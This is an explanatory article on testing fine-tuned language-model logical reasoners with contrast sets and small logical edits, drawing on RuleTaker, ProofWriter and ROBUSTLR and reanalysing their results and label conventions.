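# Testing trained rule-base reasoners with logical edits and contrast sets

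## Rule-base reasoners and why their test problems are edited

A rule-base reasoner takes a set of facts and if-then rules and judges whether a further statement follows from them. Such programs date back to the 1950s and traditionally work on logical formulas, which a person has to write first. Since 2020, researchers have also trained language models to do this directly on English sentences. They take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of this one task. These models almost always answer correctly on new problems like the ones they were trained on. But many make mistakes when someone changes a rule by a word or two, and researchers now make such changes on purpose to find out what the models have learned.

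### The task

A small example contains everything the task needs.

| | In English | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Anna is tall. | tall(Anna) |
| Fact 2 | Ben is quiet. | quiet(Ben) |
| Rule 1 | If someone is tall then they are kind. | tall(x) → kind(x) |
| Rule 2 | If someone is kind then they are round. | kind(x) → round(x) |
| Rule 3 | If someone is quiet then they are smart. | quiet(x) → smart(x) |
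| Statement | Anna is round. | round(Anna) |

The letter x stands for anyone, and the arrow means "if ... then". The facts and rules together form the rule base, which many papers call a theory. The rules are deliberately arbitrary so that general knowledge about people does not help.

The model is given the rule base and the statement and has to output a label, in this case True. In the proof, Fact 1 and Rule 1 yield "Anna is kind", and Rule 2 then yields "Anna is round". The proof applies two rules, so its depth is 2. "Anna is tall" has depth 0 because the rule base states it directly. Fact 2 and Rule 3 are distractors, since the proof doesn't use them. The rule base neither proves nor disproves "Anna is smart", so the label depends on convention. It is False under a closed-world reading and Unknown under an open-world one.

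### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built the first large collection of such problems, known as RuleTaker. Their generator creates each problem in logic and translates it into English as the last step. It draws up to 16 facts and nine rules at random, either about people and their attributes or about animals that chase, eat and like one another. Half of the problems come from rule bases that may contain "not". A conventional reasoning program then applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new conclusions, and records the proofs of each conclusion.

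The generator draws its statements from this record. At every depth up to a set maximum, it takes a proven conclusion as a True statement and the negation of a proven conclusion as a False one. It adds an equal number of statements built from facts that the program could not prove. It leaves half of these unchanged and labels them False. It negates the other half and labels them True, because RuleTaker uses negation as failure, which treats "not p" as true whenever p cannot be derived. True and False are therefore equally common, and random guessing scores 50%. Templates then turn the formulas into English. There are five datasets of 100,000 problems each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and no rule base appears in both the training and test sets.

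Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) revised this material in *ProofWriter*. They fixed faults in its handling of negation, where a bug had let through some rule bases with more than one valid assignment of truth values, and added an open-world version with the third label, Unknown. They also supplied all the proofs of each provable statement, sometimes over 3,000, and required the model to write out a proof along with the label. In two further tasks, the model had to list everything that follows from a rule base and find a single missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) credits the two datasets with establishing the basic setup but objects that ProofWriter's proofs stop at five steps.

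The details of fine-tuning depend on the model. RoBERTa reads a text and classifies it. Clark and colleagues gave it the rule base and the statement with a separator between them, and reduced its output to one number, where anything above zero meant True. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the correct labels more probable. T5 generates text. Tafjord and colleagues gave its largest version, which has 11 billion parameters, the statement and the numbered sentences of the rule base as one string. The model learned to reply with a label and a proof that cites the sentences by number.

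On in-distribution tests, which use held-out problems from the same generator as the training problems, RoBERTa scored between 99.2% and 100%, depending on the dataset. After training on problems of depth 3 at most, it still labelled 97.6% of the depth-5 problems correctly. T5 scored 99.6% under the closed-world reading and 99.7% under the open-world one. For *ROBUSTLR*, a test suite of edited rule bases, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) generated their own training data, which also included "or", and their in-distribution results were also nearly perfect. These models are small and old by now, but people still infer from such scores that a model can reason. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) presents 97.6% accuracy on RuleTaker as proof that a new architecture can do so.

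### How a shortcut earns a perfect score

Clark and colleagues had been more careful, claiming only that the model reproduced the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner and leaving open whether it was "reasoning". Even that weaker claim has support only for the kind of input the generator tends to produce.

A generator cruder than RuleTaker's might make every true statement a conclusion that its rules yield, such as "Anna is round" or "Ben is smart". Its false statements might always use an attribute that no rule ends with, such as "Anna is blue". A program could then ignore the facts and answer True whenever the last word of the statement is also the last word of some rule, and False otherwise. It would be right on every training problem and every held-out problem, because the held-out problems have the same regularity. Researchers call a feature like this word match a shortcut, meaning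 that it predicts the label in the data without being the reason the label is right.

The next edit changes Rule 2 to "If someone is kind and quiet then they are round." "Anna is round" no longer follows, because the rule base does not make Anna quiet. But the word "round" is still at the end of a rule, and the program still answers True. Testing on more problems from the same generator, however many, would not have exposed this fault.

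This trick would fail on RuleTaker, where many of the false statements are conclusions of rules whose conditions do not hold. But Clark and colleagues found something close to it when they tested their models on hand-written rule bases about electric circuits. On the largest, with twelve rules, the model trained on depths up to 5 scored 76.7%, while the one trained on depths up to 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the mistakes by the models with deeper training were on statements that some rule would have concluded if its conditions had been met. They suggest this may be because one kind of these statements was very rare in the training data.

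Other shortcuts are harder to see. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that the number of rules alone predicts a problem's label better than chance. They also found that a model with near-perfect in-distribution accuracy fails on problems from the same space when a different procedure samples them.

The proof results in ProofWriter support the same conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues trained T5 on depths up to 3 and tested it at depth 5 under the closed-world reading. The 11-billion-parameter model got 72.9% of the labels and 27.4% of the proofs right, while a 770-million-parameter version got 92.3% of the labels and 12.4% of the proofs right. Proof scoring is strict, because one wrong step makes the whole proof count as wrong. Even so, the smaller model's labels are so much more accurate than its proofs that it is hard to describe the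 model as deriving its labels from its proofs.

### Contrast sets

The idea of testing with small edits came to rule bases from other areas of language research. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) observe that datasets have systematic gaps. In one widely used collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where one sentence entails the other. A random split into training and test parts leaves such a gap in both, so a model can exploit it without penalty. Filling every gap is hopeless, so they propose adding slightly edited versions of individual test problems.

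They define this neighbourhood as follows. Let x be a test problem with correct label y, and let d measure the distance between two problems. The local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

that is, every problem x′ that lies within a small distance ε of x, together with its correct label y′. A contrast set is a sample from this set, usually with labels that differ from y. For text nobody has a satisfactory formula for d, so experts judge what counts as a small but meaningful change. In the example above, the original problem and the version with "kind and quiet" form a contrast set. One could add a third member that has the extra condition and also the fact "Anna is quiet", which makes the statement true again. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels all the members correctly.

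Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew the material, usually the dataset's creators, wrote the edits. They did not look at any model's responses while writing, because edits chosen to make one model fail would mostly reveal weaknesses specific to that model. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so one person could write 1,000 in roughly a week.

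Models at or near the best of their day did worse on the edited problems in all ten datasets. The smallest fall was 4.6 points, on a dataset about whether an argument supports a claim. The largest was 25.7 points, from 79.9 to 54.2, on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. To check whether the edited problems were simply harder, the researchers answered samples from four of the datasets themselves, and no one answered problems they had edited.

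| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments and claims) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what a word refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so greater difficulty may account for part of the model's 15.1-point loss. Difficulty explains little of the loss on the other three datasets. Gardner and colleagues stress that a good result proves less than a bad one, because failure on a contrast set shows that the model has the boundary wrong at that point, while success doesn't show that it is right at nearby points that nobody tested.

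They also doubted that a program could write such edits, because it would have to be able to do the task already to know the new label. That is true of film reviews, but for rule bases, the formal reasoner that labelled the original problem can also label the edited one. Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, run a formal reasoner on each rule base they edit to recompute the label. Rule bases therefore allow very large numbers of contrast sets with exact labels, and anyone who edits them can choose exactly which piece of logic to change.

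### Sensitivity and invariance

A sound reasoner should change its answer when an edit to the rule base changes what follows, which is called sensitivity, and keep its answer when the edit leaves what follows unchanged, which is called invariance. Adding "and quiet" to Rule 2 calls for sensitivity, because Rule 2 is part of the proof that Anna is round. A similar edit, adding "and tall" to Rule 3, should leave the answer True, because Rule 3 is a distractor for this statement. A stronger test of invariance changes only the form of a rule. In classical logic, Rule 1 can be replaced by its contrapositive, "If someone is not kind then they are not tall", without changing what follows.

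Language model testing in general uses the same division. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed it from software engineering for their CheckList method. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's two relevant kinds of test. In one, the prediction should stay the same after a change that preserves the label, and in the other the label should change in a specified way.

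Neither ability is enough without the other. A program that always answers True passes every test of invariance, and a program that switches its answer after any change passes every test in which the edit reverses the label. Training for one ability can also weaken the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that defences that train a classifier to ignore small changes make it worse at noticing the small changes that matter. Their result is not about rule bases, but it is a reason to measure both abilities.

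In logic it is also harder to tell which changes are harmless. Replacing a word with a synonym can break a proof, though testers of language models often assume it preserves the meaning. In an example from Gaskell and colleagues, one fact is that Mark is smart, and a rule applies if Mark is smart. If the fact is changed to "Mark is intelligent", the rule no longer applies, strictly speaking, and any conclusion that depended on it loses its proof. Clark and colleagues saw a conflict here, because they wanted a reasoner that is rigorous but also tolerates differences in phrasing.

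They measured both abilities in their own paper. They took true statements from rule bases without negation and removed the sentences of each rule base one at a time. In 93,232 cases the missing sentence was irrelevant to the proof, and the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. In the other 20,746 cases the proof depended on the missing sentence, and the model correctly changed its answer from True to False only 81% of the time. Overall accuracy was 96.3%, which is high mainly because irrelevant sentences were so much more common. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) reports a far wider gap for BERT and two newer models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama. All three scored 1.00 after the removal of a redundant rule, but between 0.25 and 0.295 after the removal of an essential one.

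## Settle what follows from an edited rule base

Editing a rule base means working out the new correct answer, which depends on the logic being used. In the example above, Anna is tall, and Rule 1 makes tall people kind. Suppose someone changes the rule to "If someone is tall and quiet then they are kind", and nothing in the rule base settles whether Anna is quiet. "Anna is kind" is then Unknown under some datasets' conventions and False under others'. A test suite that mixes these conventions will mark some correct answers as wrong.

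### Classical logic, forward chaining and "not"

In classical logic, a statement follows from a rule base if it is true in every situation that makes all the facts and rules true. If it is false in every such situation, its label is False, and if it is true in some and false in others, its label is Unknown.

Most of these datasets instead use forward chaining, the repeated application of rules that produced RuleTaker's labels. The program keeps a list of the facts and everything it has concluded so far.

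The word "not" also needs a convention. With explicit negation, "Anna is not quiet" goes on the list only if a fact states it or a rule concludes it. Every conclusion the program reaches this way is valid in classical logic, but it misses some valid conclusions. With negation as failure, "Anna is not quiet" holds whenever the program cannot prove that she is quiet.

Tafjord and colleagues use explicit negation in the open-world version of ProofWriter and negation as failure in the closed-world version. The closed-world version allows "not" only in rule conditions, since it would be redundant in facts and conclusions. The original RuleTaker data from Clark and colleagues also uses negation as failure, but it allows negated facts and conclusions.

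In the next table, p stands for "Anna is tall", q for "Anna is kind" and t for "Anna is quiet". The statement to judge is always q.

| Rules | Facts | Classical logic | Forward chaining, explicit negation, open world | Forward chaining, negation as failure, closed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if p then q | p | True | True | True |
| if p and t then q | p | Unknown | Unknown | False |
| if p and t then q | p, t | True | True | True |
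| if p or t then q | p | True | True | True |
| if p then not q | p | False | False | False |
| if not p then q | p | Unknown | Unknown | False |
| if not t then q | none | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| if p then q; if not p then q | none | True | Unknown | True |
| if not q then not p | p | True | Unknown | contradiction |

Only four of the nine rows have the same label throughout. In the second row, Anna might be tall, quiet and kind, or tall but neither quiet nor kind, so q is Unknown in classical logic. The closed-world reading labels it False. For "if not t then q" with no facts, the closed-world label is True, because the program cannot derive that Anna is quiet and therefore treats her as not quiet. So replacing every Unknown with False does not convert a suite from the classical reading to the closed-world one.

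The difference is large enough to distort a test. Sanyal and colleagues list the edits that ROBUSTLR makes to problems whose original answer is True. Including the originals, the list has 18 combinations of rule and facts, eight of them labeled Unknown. All eight would be False under a closed-world reading, so a flawless closed-world reasoner would get nearly half of the list wrong.

Negation as failure also allows a deletion to create a new conclusion, which is impossible in classical logic and in forward chaining with explicit negation. For example, given the rule "if not t then q" and the fact t, q is False because the fact blocks the rule. Deleting the fact makes q True. This effect makes it harder to define which sentences an answer depends on, so Clark and colleagues left negation out of their deletion test.

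Forward chaining misses a conclusion in the row with two rules. Anna is either tall or not tall, and she is kind in both cases, so q is classically True. A forward chainer with explicit negation derives nothing, because it has neither p nor "not p" as a fact. The main example in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* also needs reasoning by cases. It includes the fact that Anne is green or blue, and rules that green people are cold and blue people are cold. The paper labels "Anne is cold" True, although it defines derivation as forward chaining and a plain forward chainer could not apply either rule to that fact. A closed-world reading would be worse, because it would make both "Anne is green" and "Anne is blue" False, which contradicts the fact.

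### The contrapositive

The last row of the table replaces "if p then q" with its contrapositive, "if not q then not p", and keeps p as the fact.

In classical logic, q still follows. If q were false, the rule would give "not p", but p is a fact. Reasoning backwards from a rule's false conclusion in this way is called modus tollens.

A forward chainer with explicit negation has only p on its list. The rule's condition, "not q", is not on the list, so the program stops and q is Unknown. For this program, the two forms are different rules. If the only fact were "not q", the original rule would yield nothing and the contrapositive would yield "not p".

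No rule concludes q, so the program fails to derive it, and under negation as failure the condition "not q" holds. The rule then fires and the program adds "not p" to a list that already contains p, so the rewrite has made a consistent rule base contradictory.

Replacing a rule with its contrapositive keeps the label only where labels follow classical logic. ROBUSTLR meets this condition and uses the edit. In one of its examples, the rule base states that Charlie is tall and that if Charlie is tall then Erin is kind. The rule becomes "If Erin is not kind then Charlie is not tall," and "Erin is kind" remains True. The open-world version of ProofWriter allows the rewritten rule, but the label changes from True to Unknown under that dataset's definition of truth. The closed-world version does not allow the rule, because its conclusion is negated. The original RuleTaker format allows it, but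 the generator would discard this rule base as contradictory.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* includes contrapositives among its rewrites and keeps the original answers, which is correct in classical logic. But its forward chainer could confirm those answers only if each contrapositive were first converted back to the original rule.

Even in classical logic, replacing a rule with its contrapositive can produce a rule that a dataset's format doesn't allow. The contrapositive of "if p and t then q" is "if not q then not p or not t", but ROBUSTLR does not allow "or" in a conclusion. A rule with "or" in its condition avoids this problem because its contrapositive has "and" in the conclusion.

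For closed-world data, merging rules is a safer rewrite. "If p then q" and "if t then q" can become "if p or t then q" without changing any label in the table's three columns, as long as the facts contain no "or". With a fact like "Anne is green or blue", a program that cannot reason by cases would derive nothing from the two separate rules, but might match the merged condition word for word.

### Labels by construction

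The new labels can come either from designing the problem so that the answer is known in advance or from running a solver on each edited rule base.

Sanyal and colleagues took the first route. An earlier version of their paper explains that they wrote a new generator because RuleTaker gives no systematic control over the symbolic form of its facts and rules. Their sampler works in these steps:

1. It draws between 10 and 30 statements, negates some of them, arranges them in layers and gives each a 1 or a 0 at random.
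2. For each statement above the lowest layer, it picks one or two statements with the same number from the layer below. These become the conditions of a rule that concludes the higher statement, and if there are two, "and" or "or" joins them.
3. The statements marked 1 in the lowest layer become the facts.
4. It picks a statement to judge. A 1 means True and a 0 means Unknown, and negating a True statement gives a False one.

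This procedure never performs modus tollens, but the labels in the original problems are still classically correct as long as the sampled statements are all distinct. If every statement marked 1 is true, all the rules hold whether the statements marked 0 are all true or all false, because each rule connects only statements with the same number. Classical logic therefore leaves the statements marked 0 undecided, as the sampler does.

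Classical logic and forward chaining agree on every problem the sampler produces, including the training data. A model could therefore learn forward chaining perfectly, make no mistakes on held-out problems, and still answer Unknown on the contrapositive test whenever a problem requires modus tollens. That answer is wrong under classical logic, but the training data fits forward chaining equally well.

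The new labels for the contrast edits come from a fixed list. For example, if the original answer is True and the edit adds a new condition t with "and", the list gives Unknown. That is correct only if the answer could not be proved without the edited rule. If another rule also made Anna kind, adding "and quiet" to Rule 1 would not change the answer. Clark and colleagues guarded against this in their deletion test by counting a sentence as critical only if every proof used it. The ROBUSTLR sampler allows at most one rule to conclude each statement, which removes most alternative proofs, but an "or" further along the chain can still allow one.

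Lists of labels can also contain mistakes. ROBUSTLR's list of negation edits for false statements begins with the fact p, the rule "if p then q" and the statement q, with the label False. The label should be True under every reading in the table above. The whole list makes sense if the statement is "not q", so this is probably a misprint rather than a fault in the data. Running the listed problems through a solver would have caught it.

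### Labels from a solver

A solver can determine the correct label even when the edit is complex. Gaskell and colleagues make each edit in both the English and the formulas, then run ProbLog, a logic-programming system, under RuleTaker's conventions. When used alone, negating the statement reverses the label, and replacing a fact with a rule that yields the same fact preserves it. The effect of their third kind of edit, deleting a sentence, depends on the rest of the rule base.

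One of their examples combines all three. The original rule base states that Dave is big, so the original statement, "Dave is not big", is False. The edits change the statement to "Dave is big", replace the fact that Dave is big with the rule "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big", and delete the facts that Fiona is round and Charlie is furry. Someone who considered only the first two edits would predict True, but nothing now proves that Dave is big, so the right label is False.

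The reversal rule itself works only with two labels. In an open world, negating an Unknown statement leaves it Unknown.

Some edited rule bases have no single answer. If the rules are "if not p then q" and "if not q then p", with no facts, then under negation as failure p could be true and q false, or the other way round. Clark and colleagues avoid such loops by keeping only stratified rule bases, where the solver can settle every statement that appears after "not" before it applies the rule. An edit can introduce a loop into a rule base that had none, which is why ProbLog fails on just under 2% of the problems that Gaskell and colleagues edit.

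A solver is the better default, but only if it follows the same conventions as the training labels. When *Conflict-Aware Fusion* checked its closed-world labels with Lean, a proof checker that uses classical logic, most of its False labels failed. Contradictory premises also need a convention, because every statement follows from them in classical logic, while *Conflict-Aware Fusion* labels every statement False. When an edit also has a predictable label, comparing the prediction with the solver's result is an easy way to find errors in either one.

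### When the English does not match the formula

The solver works out each label from formulas, but the model is given the rules in English. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, a label that is correct for the formula can be wrong under the other reading.

"Or" is inclusive in these datasets, so "if Anna is tall or quiet" also covers the case where she is both. In everyday English, "or" often means one but not both. On that reading, the rule "if Anna is tall or quiet then q" does not yield q when she is both. If the only fact given is that she is tall, the answer becomes Unknown in an open world, because she might also be quiet. Adding "or both" to the rule removes the ambiguity.

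"Not" can apply to more or less of a sentence. "If someone is not tall and quiet then they are kind" may be about people who lack at least one of the two qualities, or about people who are quiet but not tall. If the only fact is "Anna is not tall", the first reading makes "Anna is kind" True, and the second leaves it Unknown in an open world. "All tall people are not kind" can mean that no tall people are kind or that only some of them are. RuleTaker's template "All ... people are ..." can produce such sentences when the conclusion is negative.

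An edit can introduce an ambiguity. One ROBUSTLR rule begins "If Charlie is tall or smart", and Charlie is tall. Adding "and round" gives "If Charlie is tall or smart and round". If "and round" applies to the whole condition, which is the reading used for the list of labels, the rule no longer fires. If it applies only to "smart", being tall is still enough. The wording "If Charlie is round and is also either tall or smart, or both" avoids the ambiguity.

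Finally, people often read "if" as "only if". Someone who says "If you finish your homework, you can watch television" usually also means that you can't watch it if you don't finish. On this reading, "if not p then q" and p together make q False. The closed-world label is also False, but the open-world label is Unknown. So a model that answers False may have misread "if" or applied a closed-world assumption learned from its training data, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

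Free rewording is riskier than using templates. For the ParaRules dataset, Clark and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rephrase facts and rules in their own words, while the labels still came from the original formulas. An automatic check ensured that each new version mentioned all the right attributes and no others, but such a check cannot detect a change in the logic. For example, one worker wrote that young, kind people "have a habit of being nice", which is weaker than saying that they are all nice.

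The most direct safeguard is to have people label a sample from the English alone and compare their answers with the solver's. Sanyal and colleagues had three computer science graduate students label 30 problems from each ROBUSTLR test set. The students' agreement was about 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high, but they still disagreed on some problems, and it is worth checking whether the English in each can be read two ways before counting the disagreement as a mistake.

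## Add "and", "or" and "not" to a rule

ROBUSTLR tests whether a trained reasoner responds correctly to one extra logical word. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned four language models until they scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on held-out problems, then added "and", "or" or "not" to a single rule in each test problem. The average scores fell to between 0.46 and 0.61. The models still solved most of the edited problems whose answer was True or False, but failed most of those whose answer was Unknown.

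### How to make the edits

Each family of edits starts from a rule base and a statement that the rule base proves or disproves. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a rule that belongs to the proof, so that the edit can affect the answer.
2. Join a new condition t to that rule's condition with "and" or "or". The original rule base must neither state t nor allow anyone to derive it.
3. In some versions, add t or "not t" to the facts.
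4. In some versions, negate the rule's conclusion.

A third family leaves out t and only puts "not" in front of the rule's condition, its conclusion or both. The rules are about named people rather than "someone" and involve either attributes ("Charlie is tall") or family relationships ("Bob is the father of John").

In the next table, p again stands for "Anna is tall", q for "Anna is kind" and t for "Anna is quiet". The statement to judge is always q. The two right-hand columns show the same edits for problems whose original answer is False.

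| Family | Rule | Facts | Label | Rule, if originally False | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | if p then q | p | True | if p then not q | False |
| "And" | if p and t then q | p | Unknown | if p and t then not q | Unknown |
| "And" | if p and t then q | p, t | True | if p and t then not q | False |
| "And" | if p and t then q | p, not t | Unknown | if p and t then not q | Unknown |
| "And" | if p and t then not q | p | Unknown | if p and t then q | Unknown |
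| "And" | if p and t then not q | p, t | False | if p and t then q | True |
| "And" | if p and t then not q | p, not t | Unknown | if p and t then q | Unknown |
| "Or" | if p or t then q | p | True | if p or t then not q | False |
| "Or" | if p or t then q | p, t | True | if p or t then not q | False |
| "Or" | if p or t then q | not p, not t | Unknown | if p or t then not q | Unknown |
| "Or" | if p or t then not q | p | False | if p or t then q | True |
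| "Or" | if p or t then not q | p, t | False | if p or t then q | True |
| "Or" | if p or t then not q | not p, not t | Unknown | if p or t then q | Unknown |
| "Not" | if p then not q | p | False | if p then q | True |
| "Not" | if not p then q | p | Unknown | if not p then not q | Unknown |
| "Not" | if not p then not q | p | Unknown | if not p then q | Unknown |

The original problem belongs to all three families, so the "and" and "or" families have seven members each and the "not" family has four.

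The right-hand columns show recalculated labels, because two of the three lists that Sanyal and colleagues print for false statements contain apparent misprints. The first row of the "or" list gives the rule "if p then q", the fact p and the label False, but the rule should be "if p then not q". The "not" list has the fault described earlier in its first two rows. Both lists are easy to correct, because swapping q and "not q" in every rule exchanges True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged.

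The third "and" edit adds the fact that Anna is not quiet. The answer is still Unknown because the rule gives no information about people who don't meet its condition. A model that treats "if" as "only if" would answer False.

With "or", being tall is enough to make Anna kind, whether or not she meets the new condition. The answer becomes Unknown only when the edit also removes the fact that she is tall and adds that she is neither tall nor quiet. This is the largest change in the suite because it alters the rule and two facts.

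### Training sets and models

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether a model does better on operators that appear in its training data. They generated four training sets of 50,000 problems each. The set they call NOT allows negation but only one condition per rule. AND+NOT also has rules with "and", OR+NOT has rules with "or", and All has both. Every set includes negation because without it no statement could be False. The three contrast sets, one for each family, contain 20,000 test instances each.

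They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, T5-Large and T5-3B on each training set separately. RoBERTa-Large had already been trained on reading-comprehension questions from school exams. T5-11B took so much computation to train that they used only the All set and stopped after two passes through it. They tested the fifth model, GPT-3, without fine-tuning it, on 500 problems from each set. Its prompt included three solved examples, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe".

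The main measure is a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of problems with that label that the model labels correctly and the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct. The weighted score averages these F1 values, weighting each label by how common it is. Sanyal and colleagues calculate the score within each family and then average over families.

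All the fine-tuned models in the next table had training on the All set.

| | Held-out problems | "And" | "Or" | "Not" | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3, prompted | – | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
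| People | – | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The three students who labelled a sample of the problems made some mistakes, but they scored 27 points higher than the best model.

Held-out scores do not predict which model performs best on the edits. RoBERTa-Large has the highest held-out score and T5-3B the lowest, yet T5-3B scores 11 points higher than RoBERTa-Large on the contrast sets. Size helps, but going from 3 to 11 billion parameters added only three points. T5-3B and T5-11B may have done better partly because they fitted the training data less closely, and the experiment can't separate that effect from size.

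### Unknown is the label that fails

Sanyal and colleagues also sorted the edits by the operators they add and concluded that negation is the hardest of the three to learn. RoBERTa-Large, for example, scores 0.81 on edits that only add "or", 0.41 on edits that only add "and" and 0.26 on edits that only add "not". But these groups also differ in how many of their problems have the answer Unknown.

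| Edit group | Share of answers that are Unknown | RoBERTa-Large | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original problems) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "Or" | 0 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| "Or" with "not" | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| "And" | 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| "Not" | 2/3 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| "And" with "not" | 3/4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The scores fall as the share of Unknown answers rises, except that RoBERTa-Large does slightly better on the last group than on the one before it. The ranking of operators could therefore mostly reflect their different mixes of labels. The same may be true of the human scores, which put the three families in the same order.

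The results by label point the same way. They come from the same models, again after training on All.

| | True and False, all three sets | Unknown, "and" | Unknown, "or" | Unknown, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.76–0.93 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| T5-Large | 0.90–0.95 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| T5-3B | 0.91–0.96 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

These figures make sense only as the share of each label's problems that a model gets right, because an ordinary F1 score for True or False could not stay near 0.9 if the model also gave those answers to so many Unknown problems. With the other three training sets, the Unknown score never exceeds 0.53.

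RoBERTa-Large has a separate difficulty with "not". It gets 76% of the True and False problems in the "not" set right. Half of those are unedited originals, all of which it gets right, so it must get only about half of the others right. In these, adding or removing a "not" in the conclusion reverses the answer. By the same calculation, T5-Large gets about 82% of the reversed problems right, and T5-3B about 95%. On this evidence, negation is hard for RoBERTa-Large, but there is little support for saying the same of T5-3B.

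Sanyal and colleagues suggest that Unknown is harder to predict than the other labels, and that larger models learn it better. But they balanced the labels in the training data, and the models make almost no mistakes on held-out problems from the same generator, where Unknown is about as common as True or False. So the models can recognise a statement that nothing proves, but they fail when one of these edits is the reason it has no proof.

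### What the training data leaves open

A likely explanation is that the generator described earlier makes rules only between statements with the same number, 1 or 0, so when a rule has two conditions, either both hold or neither can be proved.

In the training data, a rule like "If Anna is tall and quiet then she is kind" appears only when Anna is both tall and quiet, or when nothing proves that she is either. In the first case she is kind, and in the second the answer is Unknown. Replacing "and" with "or" would not change either answer. The generator never produces the situation in the first "and" edit, where Anna is tall but may not be quiet. A model can therefore train on thousands of rules with "and" and thousands with "or" without having to distinguish the two words.

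Something similar happens with "not". The generator negates some statements when it first samples them, and they keep their "not" wherever they appear in the facts and rules. A rule that begins "If Anna is not tall" may come with the fact "Anna is not tall" or with no fact about her height. It can come with the fact "Anna is tall" only if the generator samples the same statement twice. "Not" affects the label only when the conclusion is "Anna is kind" and the statement to judge is "Anna is not kind", or the other way round.

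A simple program could apply a rule whenever at least one of its conditions matches a fact, ignoring "not" when it checks for a match. It would use "not" only when comparing the final conclusion with the statement. This program would be right on every problem the generator produces. On the contrast sets, it would get every True and False problem right and every Unknown problem wrong.

| | "And" | "Or" | "Not" |
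|---|---|---|---|
| The simple program | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| T5-Large | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The program's scores come from applying the weighted F1 formula to the table of edits. They are close to both models' overall scores, and also to T5-Large's scores on each label. A cruder program that ignores the facts, like the word-matching one described earlier, would score the same on the edits but fail on held-out problems.

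The match is not exact. The program never misses a reversed conclusion, while RoBERTa-Large misses about half of them. T5-3B gets between 30% and 43% of the Unknown problems right, so it must have a better method for at least those. The models may also have learned several imperfect methods that happen to give similar totals.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is not enough to teach the operators, and call for models with better inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to prefer some solutions over others. But their generator produced training data that contains every operator and almost none of the cases in which the operators make a difference. A fairer test of fine-tuning would include rules with one condition that holds and another that does not. The low scores are still a failure, because the models had met the ordinary English meaning of "and" many times before fine-tuning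 and often did not apply it afterwards.

### Why training on the same operator helps only partly

Scores for RoBERTa-Large after each kind of training show what happens when a model has seen an operator before.

| Training set | "And" edits | "Or" edits | "Not" edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| AND+NOT | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| OR+NOT | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

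Adding "and" to the training data raises the score on "and" edits from 0.28 to 0.50, and adding "or" raises the score on "or" edits from 0.62 to 0.74. Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training on an operator helps a model understand it. But if the models were learning what each word means, the All set should give the best results on both kinds of edit. It does for "or" edits, but its score on "and" edits is nine points below that of AND+NOT.

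The conflict is clearer in T5-3B. Training it on OR+NOT instead of NOT alone raises its score on "or" edits from 0.61 to 0.74 but lowers its score on "and" edits from 0.56 to 0.37. Training on "or" seems to make the model more likely to apply a rule when only one condition holds. This is correct for "or" but wrong for "and", and nothing in the training data corrects the error.

The gain on "and" after training on AND+NOT has a similar explanation. That set contains no rules with "or", so it gives a model less evidence that one condition is enough. But it doesn't show that both are necessary either. After this training, RoBERTa-Large gets similar scores on "and" and "or" edits, 0.50 and 0.56. It appears to have become less likely to apply rules with two conditions, whichever word joins them.

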